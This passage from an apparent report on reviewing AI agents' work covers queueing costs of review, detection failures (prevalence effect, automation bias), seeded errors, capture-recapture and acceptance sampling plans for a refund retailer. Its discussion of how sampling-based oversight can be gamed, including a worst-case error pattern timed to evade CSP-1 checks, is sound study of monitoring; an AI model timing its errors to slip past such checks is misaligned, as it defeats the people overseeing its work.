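The experiment tested only one reviewer model and stated the costs in its prompt, so it mostly shows that the model does the arithmetic it is given. That is still useful to a firm that uses automated reviewers. Human reviewers rarely see the costs, and their attention can lapse in ways that this model's lookups did not.

### What a queue does to the price of a minute

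Each minute a reviewer spends on a claim costs wages and keeps the other claims waiting. In *Queue & AI*, Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo work out how that waiting changes the best length of a check.

#### Waiting time

They treat the reviewing team as a single server. Tasks arrive at random, at an average rate λ, and each needs m minutes of attention on average, including any correction work that comes back later. If the team can supply one minute of attention per minute, it is busy for a share ρ = λ × m of the time. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is then

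W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × m

where v measures how much the attention time varies from task to task (its variance divided by the square of its mean). The first factor matters most. It is 4 when the team is busy 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and infinite at 100%.

If one reviewer spends exactly three minutes on every claim and is busy 95% of the time, a claim waits 28.5 minutes on average. If the reviewer cuts each check to two and a half minutes and claims keep arriving at the same rate, the average wait falls to less than five minutes. Anyone who manages that queue has a strong reason to ask for the shorter check.

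#### The congestion cost and the risk threshold

Bartolucci and Vivo turn this into a price, the congestion cost θ. It is the cost of the extra waiting when the average task takes a little more of the team's time:

θ = cost of one task waiting a minute × λ × increase in W per extra minute of attention

θ rises steeply as the team nears full capacity. If more tasks of the same kind arrive and the team goes from 80% to 90% busy, θ more than quadruples.

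Next, the reviewer glances at a draft and forms an estimate π of the probability that it contains an error. Vague citations or a missing calculation would raise the estimate. With K for the loss from an escaped error, the reviewer picks the V that minimises

θ × V + π × K × exp(−V / κ)

This is the retailer's problem again, with θ in place of the wage and a separate risk for each item. The solution has the same form:

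review the draft only if π > θ × κ / K

V* = κ × ln(π × K / (θ × κ))

(In their paper, κ is the rate of search, the reciprocal of the mean search time used here, so it appears on the other side of the fraction.) A longer queue therefore raises the risk threshold, so more drafts go through unread, and shortens the check on every draft still above the threshold.

The length of the checks also determines how long the queue is, so Bartolucci and Vivo look for a value of θ at which the resulting checks produce exactly that much congestion. There can be more than one such value, and they report the lowest, which describes the least congested state.

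#### What happens when the work gets riskier

The numerical example compares two workflows in which tasks arrive at the same rate but risky drafts are more common in the second. The search rate is 2 per hour, expressed here as a mean search time of half an hour, and K is 2.

| | Ordinary mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion cost θ | 0.426 | 1.316 |
| Risk threshold | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Share of time the team is busy | 50% | 62% |
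| Average wait | 45 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Best check on a draft with a 30% risk | 31 minutes | none |
| Best check on a draft with a 50% risk | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |

The same draft, with a 30% chance of being wrong, gets half an hour of review in the first workflow and none in the second. This is because other drafts have become riskier and reviewers spend their time on those instead, not because the reviewers are tired or careless.

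Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from a real workplace, so the direction of the change matters more than its size. The change may well be too large, because the model holds K fixed as the queue grows. Part of the loss from an escaped error is the time the same team spends correcting it, and that time also becomes more valuable as the queue grows. A reviewer who took this into account would raise the threshold by less.

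In the refund example, assuming no start-up time, the first moments of a check prevent losses at a rate of 96 cents a minute, while wages cost 67 cents a minute. If delay added 15 cents to the cost of a minute, the best length for a check would fall from 55 seconds to 25. If it added 30 cents, the retailer should stop checking.

#### When shorter checks make the queue longer

Cutting review short can also add work, because a missed error may take a long time to fix later. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual work that takes about an hour per task with AI-assisted work that takes half an hour to review and, 15% of the time, comes back for lengthy correction. The AI-assisted tasks are quicker on average, at 51 minutes, but their times vary far more. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it. AI shortens the wait only when the manual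 team is busy more than about 76% of the time.

This gives a team some reason to keep its checks long, but only if the errors come back to that team. At the retailer, a customer who is wrongly refused and then shops elsewhere adds nothing to the queue.

The threshold rule has two other weaknesses. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that in fraud detection, people who learn which cases get little review can aim just below the threshold. The rule also needs a risk signal that tracks actual risk. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models scientific journals, where editors use a submission's scope to judge whether it deserves attention. As AI makes ambitious-looking papers easier to produce, scope becomes less informative, and reviewers spend more of their time on weak work. Because they are volunteers, they respond by reviewing less. A firm's paid reviewers may not cut back, but polished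 output from an agent could mislead them, much as ambitious scope misleads editors.

### How people respond to a queue

The idea that a busy expert should check less is older than AI agents. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, studied a service in which an expert runs a series of imperfect tests on each customer while others wait. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to accept less certainty as the queue grows. Sometimes the expert should even give a diagnosis that the test results contradict, which would never make sense without a queue.

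People don't follow this policy closely. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped testing too soon when the queue was short and too late when it was long. Their diagnoses were less accurate and their congestion costs higher than under the best policy. This is some reason to doubt that reviewers will shorten their checks as sharply as in the model when work piles up, or that they use slack time well.

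Outside the laboratory, less time seems to mean weaker checks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion, then search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming contests, participants usually reviewed AI-written code in small pieces, but when time ran short they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny.

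The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment about doubled.

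That looks like a cut in depth, and coverage also fell. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment dropped from 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from 19% to 84%. The remaining careful reviews did not get faster. Among merged pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and about 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review. One possible explanation is that a reviewer has to understand a piece of code before finding anything wrong with it, so a few seconds' glance is worth little. Another is that an automated substitute was available.

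The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But that measure excludes defects nobody has noticed yet, and the company may have chosen its safer changes to go without review, consistent with the threshold rule.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline across open-source AI projects on GitHub. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of changed code, whether or not the code showed traces of AI authorship. Comment counts are only a rough guide to how many errors reviewers catch, though, because a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without commenting.

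## How many errors reviewers catch and how to measure it

The refund example assumes that a three-minute check catches 70% of errors, but detection rates can vary widely between checks of the same length. They depend on how rare errors are, what the agent has already suggested and, to a lesser extent, how long the reviewer has been working.

### Long sessions

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes laboratory findings going back to the 1940s that people who watch for occasional signals often miss more of them, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly after 15 to 20 minutes. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, is probably why the European Union limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time.

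Real screeners sustain their performance better than this. In a laboratory test, 71 professionals inspected images for an hour, some with a break every 20 minutes. Neither group got worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, though the group without breaks reported more distress. In a four-month field study at a European airport, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour without a break. The share of test threats they found fell over a session only when they inspected many images a minute. Differences between individual screeners explained about 10% of the variation in detection, while time, workload and the other measured conditions together explained about 2%.

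The classic decline therefore probably applies most to someone who watches an agent run and waits for a reason to interrupt. A refund reviewer makes a decision every few minutes, which is closer to a screener's job. For that kind of work, pace seems to matter more than session length, at least for the first hour.

### Rare errors

The rarity of errors is a bigger problem. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search simulated baggage images for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This increase in misses, called the prevalence effect, occurs even when people can look for as long as they like.

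One possible explanation is that people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times start to do it automatically. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says this explains the effect in some circumstances, but that trained radiologists and security officers show it too.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from a real workplace. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Cancers still made up only about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted ones. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers.

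Fifteen cancers had been missed in the clinic. In the laboratory, seven of these were found by all six readers and each of the other eight by at least one, so the signs were visible. The comparison isn't perfect, because the readers knew the laboratory session was an experiment. But if that affected their motivation, Evans and colleagues would expect them to have tried harder in the clinic, where the cases looked like real patients.

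Reviewers may also be worse at catching rare kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 banned items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A refund reviewer who sees wrong amounts every day and a forged receipt once a year may be good at catching wrong amounts but poor at catching forgeries. The overall detection rate would not show this difference, which is a problem if forgeries cost more.

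Adding reviewers doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. If each person is right about a cancerous cell with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

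q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

This is lower than q whenever q is below one half. A firm would do better to recheck any item that even one reviewer questions, though this would also produce more false alarms.

### How falling detection raises the break-even rate

Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors when the agents improve. Suppose the error rate of the retailer's agents falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the detection rate falls from 70% to 40% as errors become rarer. The table uses the full loss of $300 and assumes people review all 10,000 claims, at a cost of $20,000 a week.

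| Error rate | Detection rate | Errors caught a week | Loss prevented | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 140 | $42,000 | 0.95% |
| 0.5% | 70% | 35 | $10,500 | 0.95% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 20 | $6,000 | 1.67% |

Review now looks less worthwhile because there are fewer errors to catch and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. At an error rate of 0.5%, full review would lose money even if detection had stayed at 70%. The fall in detection changes the decision at somewhat higher error rates. If detection declines in a straight line from 70% to 40%, review stops paying for itself when the error rate falls to 1.22%, rather than the 0.95% that would apply if detection stayed at 70%.

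The fall in detection also makes the agents look more accurate than they are. A manager who sees 20 corrections a week and still assumes reviewers catch 70% of errors would estimate the error rate at 0.29%.

A drop to 40% is an assumption and may be too steep, because most of the experiments compare rare targets with very common ones, and a 2% error rate is already low. Evans and colleagues thought raising the share of cancers from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to change the effect. The game data suggest that rarity still matters below 1%, but players may behave differently from paid reviewers.

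#### What raises detection again

Telling reviewers how common errors are may not be enough. Buser told the screeners in the laboratory what share of bags contained a threat, but they still took about 20 minutes to adjust to that rate.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed, including showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, splitting the image in two, and making people wait before they answer. Filming people improved their detection in general but didn't reduce the prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one method in a series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues helped people find rare targets. That method, inserting bursts of common targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

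Becker and colleagues asked 102 participants to search for a letter T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Mixing in 50 more displays with a known T, and telling people afterwards that it had been there, improved detection in the other displays with almost no change in false alarms. When people had to look for both T and O, detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. Planted refund errors would therefore need to resemble real ones. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, inserting known cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

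Planted errors could still change the retailer's decision. Under the straight-line assumption, reviewers catch 50% of errors when the error rate is 1%, so full review would prevent $15,000 of losses but cost $20,000. Planting about 100 errors a week would raise the apparent error rate to 2% and add about $200 in review costs. If the higher rate brought detection back to 70%, review would prevent $21,000 of losses, slightly more than its total cost of about $20,200.

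### Deference to the agent

Unlike a baggage screener, a person reviewing an agent's work also sees the agent's answer. This can lead to automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures may not carry over to a working clinic.

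The work needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If the retailer's reviewers can approve a claim with one click but must fill in a form to change the decision, the form probably lowers the detection rate.

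Deference to the AI is a particular problem for firms that send people only the cases on which the AI has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 such questions, and the AI had got 76 of them wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

Other recent studies also found low detection rates. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. At those overall rates, the retailer's reviewers would object to 88 bad decisions and 980 good ones each week.

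In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three laboratory experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These figures may understate how well a person can review, because the agents also caught errors. The person noticed problems the agents had missed, such as measurements drifting towards the wrong kind of structure.

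Some errors also get past the tests that a reviewer relies on. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave people agent-written code that was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that the supplied tests didn't reveal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that the tests didn't reveal, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

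### What approval rates and review times show

Most firms already record how often reviewers approve the agent's work and how long they take. Neither figure gives the detection rate. Without false alarms, the approval rate is

approval rate = 1 − p × d

The retailer's reviewers approve 98.6% of claims. They would approve the same share if the agents made twice as many errors and the reviewers caught half the percentage of errors they catch now. A reviewer who rejected 140 claims at random would also have a 98.6% approval rate, and would catch about three of the 200 errors.

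Review times are only slightly more informative. Someone who approves a long file in two seconds can't have read it, but spending three minutes on it doesn't prove that they did. A reviewer who speeds up also isn't necessarily missing more errors. In Buser's field study, screeners got faster during a session, yet at low and average workloads they found as many threats as before.

### Seeded errors

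A firm can measure detection directly by planting errors. The retailer could copy some old claims, attach a wrong decision to each and mix them into the queue, making sure that no money is paid out on them. The detection rate is the share of these planted errors that reviewers correct. Only corrections count, because the experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a bad rating without changing their own.

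Suppose reviewers find 60 out of 100 seeded errors. The estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

or roughly 50% to 70%. Halving the width of the interval would take 400 seeded errors. But the rough estimate may be all the retailer needs. Across that range, the break-even error rate is between 2.4% and 3.3% at the firm's $120 loss, and between 0.96% and 1.3% at the full $300 loss. With agents that get 2% of claims wrong, full review doesn't pay in the first case and does in the second.

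The retailer's 70% may be too high for work that involves careful reading. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests of scientific peer review in which 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a paper, and 522 others found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training packages helped only modestly.

#### False threats at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

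In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many threats it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average screener found fewer than 90% of the threats.

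The standard formula for a test that is k times as long is

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the original reliability. Reaching 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for the person, therefore takes about 1.7 times as many threats. Reaching 0.9 takes almost four times as many.

If refund reviewers varied as much as screeners do, the retailer would need about 1,300 seeded errors to compare its 13 reviewers with a reliability of 0.7. Seeding them at a rate of 3% would take just over four weeks and cost about $600 a week in checking time, plus the work of creating the false claims.

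The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items, and those who did better on projected threats also did better on these tests. But the projected threats were easier to find, so a screener who catches 90% of them probably catches less than 90% of real ones. Scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the pictures. Screeners who only ever see fictional threats may also assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat.

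Seeding also measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A retailer that seeds only wrong amounts won't learn how often its reviewers overlook a missing receipt. It also won't learn how often they flag correct decisions as errors unless it plants some correct decisions too.

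### A second independent reviewer

The retailer can avoid inventing errors by having two people check the same claims without seeing each other's results. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture. For reviewers A and B,

estimated errors = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

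A's detection rate = found by both / found by B

Suppose A finds 35 errors in 2,500 claims, B finds 30, and 21 of the errors are found by both. The estimated total is 35 × 30 / 21 = 50 errors, of which A caught 70% and B caught 60%. Together they found 44, so both missed about six. The second check costs $5,000, but unlike seeding it also finds real errors that the retailer can correct.

The formula assumes that A and B miss errors independently. Suppose instead that ten of the 50 errors cannot be seen from the claim file. A finds 30 of the other 40 and B finds 24, with 18 found by both. The formula then estimates 40 errors in total, and A appears to catch 75% of errors when the true figure is 60%. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how dependent mistakes affect a related method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers.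 Epping and colleagues give a reason to expect such dependence, because rarity makes everyone prone to the same kind of miss.

False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If A and B in the original example each add five false alarms, with none in common, the estimated total rises from 50 to 67. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error before the retailer uses the formula.

### Blind re-audit

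A firm can also have a more careful auditor recheck a random sample of the claims that reviewers approved. The audit should be blind, meaning the auditor doesn't know what the agent or the first reviewer decided. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of cancers that radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person rereading an old mammogram knows that cancer appeared later.

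Re-audit uses real errors in their natural proportions, but it needs a large sample. With full review, the retailer's staff approve 9,860 claims a week, and 60 of these contain an error. An auditor who rechecks 500 can expect to find about three. Finding three is consistent with about 12 to 170 errors among all the approved claims. Since reviewers corrected 140 errors that week, the auditor can only place the detection rate between 45% and 92%. Seeding 100 errors gives a much narrower range with a fifth as many checks.

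The auditor can be wrong too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a comparison of AI and human audits of the same 340 statistical claims. The two audits agreed on 86% of the claims, and a third check of the disagreements found mistakes on both sides. That check couldn't reveal mistakes that both audits made. The retailer can estimate how many errors its auditor misses by planting errors in the audit sample as well.

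## Reviewing a sample instead of everything

A firm that can't tell its risky items from its safe ones can check a random sample and use the result to decide whether to check the rest. Quality engineers call this acceptance sampling. According to *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), American manufacturers in the 1920s and 1930s usually inspected every item or a fixed share, such as 10%. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed a cheaper method, which used probability theory to keep bad batches away from the buyer at the lowest inspection cost (*A Method of Sampling Inspection*, 1929). The US Army adopted sampling in 1942, and Richter and Lorber credit it with substantially reducing the number of government inspectors.

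Mood's result means that sampling is worthwhile only if the error rate can change. The plans below are ways to notice when the agents have got worse and react before many errors get past review.

### One day's claims at a time

A single sampling plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. Reviewers check n items from a batch. If they find c errors or fewer, the batch passes. If they find more, they check the whole batch and correct what they find. When the agents' error rate is p, the chance that a batch passes is

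P(pass) = sum, for k from 0 to c, of [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

A textbook chapter, *Attribute Sampling Plans*, works through a plan that checks 50 items from each batch of 2,000 (n = 50) and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective (c = 2). The batch size matches the retailer's daily volume, since its agents decide 2,000 claims a day, five days a week. Assume for now that reviewers catch every error in the claims they check. At an error rate of 2%, the sample contains no errors on 36% of days, one on 37% and two on 19%, so the batch passes on 92% of days.

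| Agents' error rate | Chance that a day's claims pass | Average checks a day | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 77 | 0.96% |
| 2% | 92% | 203 | 1.80% |
| 4.5% | 61% | 815 | 2.67% |
| 10% | 11% | 1,782 | 1.09% |

Plotting the second column against the first gives the plan's acceptance curve. Statisticians read two risks from it. The producer's risk is the chance that a good batch fails, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a bad one passes. Firms conventionally aim for a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%. If the retailer regards a 2% error rate as good and 10% as bad, its risks are 8% and 11%. The manager who chooses n and c pays $3,900 for extra checks when a good day fails, but other people bear most of the loss when a bad day passes.

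A larger sample can reduce both the risk of rejecting a good batch and the risk of passing a bad one. If reviewers check 134 items from a batch of 1,000 and allow up to three errors, they will pass 97% of batches with a 1% error rate and only 8% of those with a 5% error rate. They can get almost the same protection with fewer checks by starting with 88 items and checking another 88 only when the first result is unclear.

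The last column of the table rises and then falls. When the agents make few errors, few can get through, and when they make many, most days fail and reviewers check everything. The peak, about 2.7% here, is the average outgoing quality limit, or AOQL. It is the highest long-run error rate that customers would face under the plan, whatever the agents' error rate. Customers would be better off with agents that get 10% of claims wrong than with agents that get 2% wrong, because the retailer would review nearly all of the worse agents' work. Girshick (1948) pointed out in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* that this protection requires a lot of inspection.

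The AOQL is also an average over many batches, so a single day can be much worse. If the error rate jumped to 5% one day, that day's claims would still have a 54% chance of passing, with about 97 errors among the unchecked claims.

Sampling can look like a better bargain than it is when it is compared only with full inspection. In an example from *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974), 4% of items are defective and each defect that gets through costs $30. Sampling costs $1.36 an item and full inspection costs $1.60, but inspecting nothing would cost only $1.20. The defect rate in the example is constant, so sampling has no change in it to detect.

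### Dodge's plan for a continuous stream

Customers don't send refund claims in batches, and holding a day's decisions until reviewers have checked a sample would delay them all. In 1943 Dodge published a plan for items that arrive one after another, now known as CSP-1. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Check every item until i in a row are free of errors.
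2. Then check only a fraction f, chosen without bias. At the first error, go back to step 1.

Suppose the retailer sets i at 100 and f at 10%. With perfect detection, the average number of claims in each step is

full review = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i)

sampling = 1 / (f × p)

At an error rate of 2%, reviewers check 327 claims on average before they have seen 100 clean ones in a row. Another 500 then go by under sampling, of which they check 50, before an error sends them back. They have checked 377 claims out of 827, or 46%. In general,

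share checked = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the share reviewed falls to 15.5%. The plan's main attraction is that this happens without anyone having to estimate the error rate or decide to cut review.

The average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) is about 1.1%, and the agents reach it when their own error rate is just over 2%. The retailer is therefore close to the point where the most errors escape review. Fewer would escape if its agents made either more or fewer errors.

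#### What happens when reviewers miss errors

These results hold only if reviewers catch every error. When a reviewer misses an error, the plan counts the claim as clean, so the share checked depends on d × p instead of p. The table compares perfect reviewers with the retailer's reviewers, who catch 70% of errors.

| Agents' error rate | Share checked, perfect reviewers | Escaped errors a week | Share checked, 70% detection | Escaped errors a week |
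|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15.5% | 42 | 13.6% | 45 |
| 1% | 23% | 77 | 18% | 87 |
| 2% | 46% | 109 | 31% | 156 |
| 4% | 87% | 53 | 66% | 216 |
| 10% | almost 100% | 0 | 99% | 304 |

At a 2% error rate, imperfect reviewers check 31% of claims, while perfect reviewers would check 46%. The difference saves the retailer about $2,900 a week in wages, and its log shows long runs of claims with no recorded errors. However, the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) no longer holds. At high error rates the plan returns to full review, but the reviewers still miss 30% of the errors.

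The plan sends reviewers fewer claims when they miss more errors. If they caught only 35% of errors, it would send them 18% of claims, and if they approved everything without looking, it would send them 10% after the first 100 claims. A firm under cost pressure could easily mistake this drop in review for success. Seeding errors is the natural safeguard, because it measures d separately from the results that control the plan.

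False alarms, by contrast, increase the share of claims that reviewers check. If reviewers also flagged 1% of correct claims, and each flag sent the team back to full review, they would check about 55%.

Australia's agriculture department uses continuous sampling plans to inspect imports that it considers a low biosecurity risk. In *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, Decrouez and Robinson developed methods for estimating how often those goods fail to meet the rules. They assume perfect inspection, which they admit is unlikely in practice, but they expect their conclusions to hold without it. They also show that dividing errors found by items checked can give a biased estimate, because the results determine when each cycle of checking ends. A retailer that calculated its agents' error rate this way from a CSP-1 log would face this bias, and its count would also leave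 out the errors that reviewers missed.

#### Gentler versions

A single error restores full review, which makes CSP-1 tiring to run. If reviewers caught every error and the error rate were 2%, the retailer would switch from full review to sampling and back about twelve times a week. Hryniewicz calls this the plan's weakest point. A variant called CSP-2 returns to full review only if reviewers find a second error soon after the first. It tolerates the occasional error but reacts more slowly to a sudden drop in quality, so CSP-3 adds a check of the next four items after any error. The standards body ASTM also publishes a version, CSP-T, that lowers the sampling rate further when quality is very good.

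Skip-lot sampling applies the same idea to whole batches, as SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* explains. The retailer could inspect every day's claims until enough days in a row had passed inspection, and then inspect only some days. This is simpler to staff, but a day that would have failed can go unchecked.

### The worst case

Dodge's limit requires a process in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability that an item is defective, with each item independent of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that CSP-1 still has a limit without those conditions, although a different one. With perfect detection, it is

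worst case = (1/f − 1) / (1/f + i)

For the retailer this is 9 / 110, or about 8.2%, more than seven times the ordinary AOQL.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the agents make no errors under full review and get every claim wrong under sampling. After 100 correct claims, reviewers switch to sampling, which gives each claim a one-in-ten chance of being checked. On average, they catch an error on the tenth claim, after missing nine. They then return to full review, the agents stop making errors, and the cycle repeats. Reviewers therefore miss an average of nine errors in every 110 claims, or 818 a week.

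Hryniewicz reports the criticism that this requires an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and prefers a model in which the error rate stays at an acceptable level and then suddenly jumps. CSP-1 handles such a jump fairly well. On average, about nine errors escape between the jump and the first error a perfect reviewer finds, however high the new rate is. If the reviewer detects only 70% of the errors in the work they check, about 13 escape.

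A firm that does worry about the demon can use a different kind of plan. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz published a family of them in 1945, and Girshick describes a simple one. The retailer would divide a day's 2,000 claims, in order, into 200 groups of ten and check one claim at random from each group. On finding a third error, reviewers would check every claim in all the remaining groups. With k claims in a group, N groups and m errors allowed before full review, the limit is

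(k − 1) / k × m / N = 0.9 × 3 / 200 = 1.35%

This holds for any pattern of errors over the day, provided that reviewers catch every error in the claims they check and nobody can predict which claims they will pick. At a steady 2% error rate, the retailer would check about 40% of claims and leave errors in 1.2% of all claims, much the same as under CSP-1. Girshick warns that errors can still arrive in bunches, so a good long-run average may do little for people whose claims fall in a bad stretch. The US Census Bureau used a similar plan to control errors in coding and card punching, work that is much more like deciding refunds than making telephone parts is.

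### Stepping review up and down

Most firms that sample batches take their plans from tables descended from US military standards, which link each plan to a stricter and a looser version. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets the rules for moving between them. Inspectors start with normal inspection and tighten it if two batches fail within five consecutive batches. They return to normal after five batches in a row pass. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, sampling has to stop until the supplier fixes the problem.

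Reduced inspection is harder to qualify for, because ten batches in a row must pass with few errors in total, and production must be steady. One failed batch or irregular production ends it.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the three versions for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items where the buyer wants an error rate of at most 1.5%. The retailer's daily batch is in that range.

| Inspection | Checks a day | Errors allowed | Chance of passing at 2% | Chance of passing at 5% |
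|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 50 | 4 (but 3 or 4 restore normal inspection) | more than 99% | 90% |
| Normal | 125 | 5 | 96% | 40% |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 76% | 12% |

Suppose the retailer qualifies for reduced inspection and then ignores the rules for leaving it. It saves $150 a day, and this causes no problems while the agents' error rate stays low. If the error rate later rises to 5%, the day's claims still pass inspection nine times out of ten, and about 87 of the 100 daily errors go undetected even with perfect reviewers. If the retailer followed the rules, it would leave the reduced plan after about two days on average at that error rate. Once it reached tightened inspection, about 12 errors a day would go undetected.

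Stepping up review after failures also makes the small samples safe. *AQL Based Acceptance Sampling Schemes* compares two plans that give the same protection. One checks 200 items from each batch and tightens after failures, while the other always checks 359. A firm that steps review down but never up gets the smaller samples without the protection that justified them.

Under cost pressure, a company may reduce review and then fail to restore it, because reducing it saves money at once and restoring it needs people who may have left. With agents at a 0.5% error rate, CSP-1 requires less than 80 hours of checking a week from the retailer, which two reviewers can handle. When an error turns up, claims need checking at a rate of 500 hours a week. If the retailer has kept only two reviewers, it can let the queue grow or treat the error as a one-off. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*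 forbids continuous sampling unless the plant has enough space, equipment and staff for full inspection when the plan calls for it. To meet a similar condition, the retailer would have to spend part of the apparent saving from sampling on keeping trained reviewers available.

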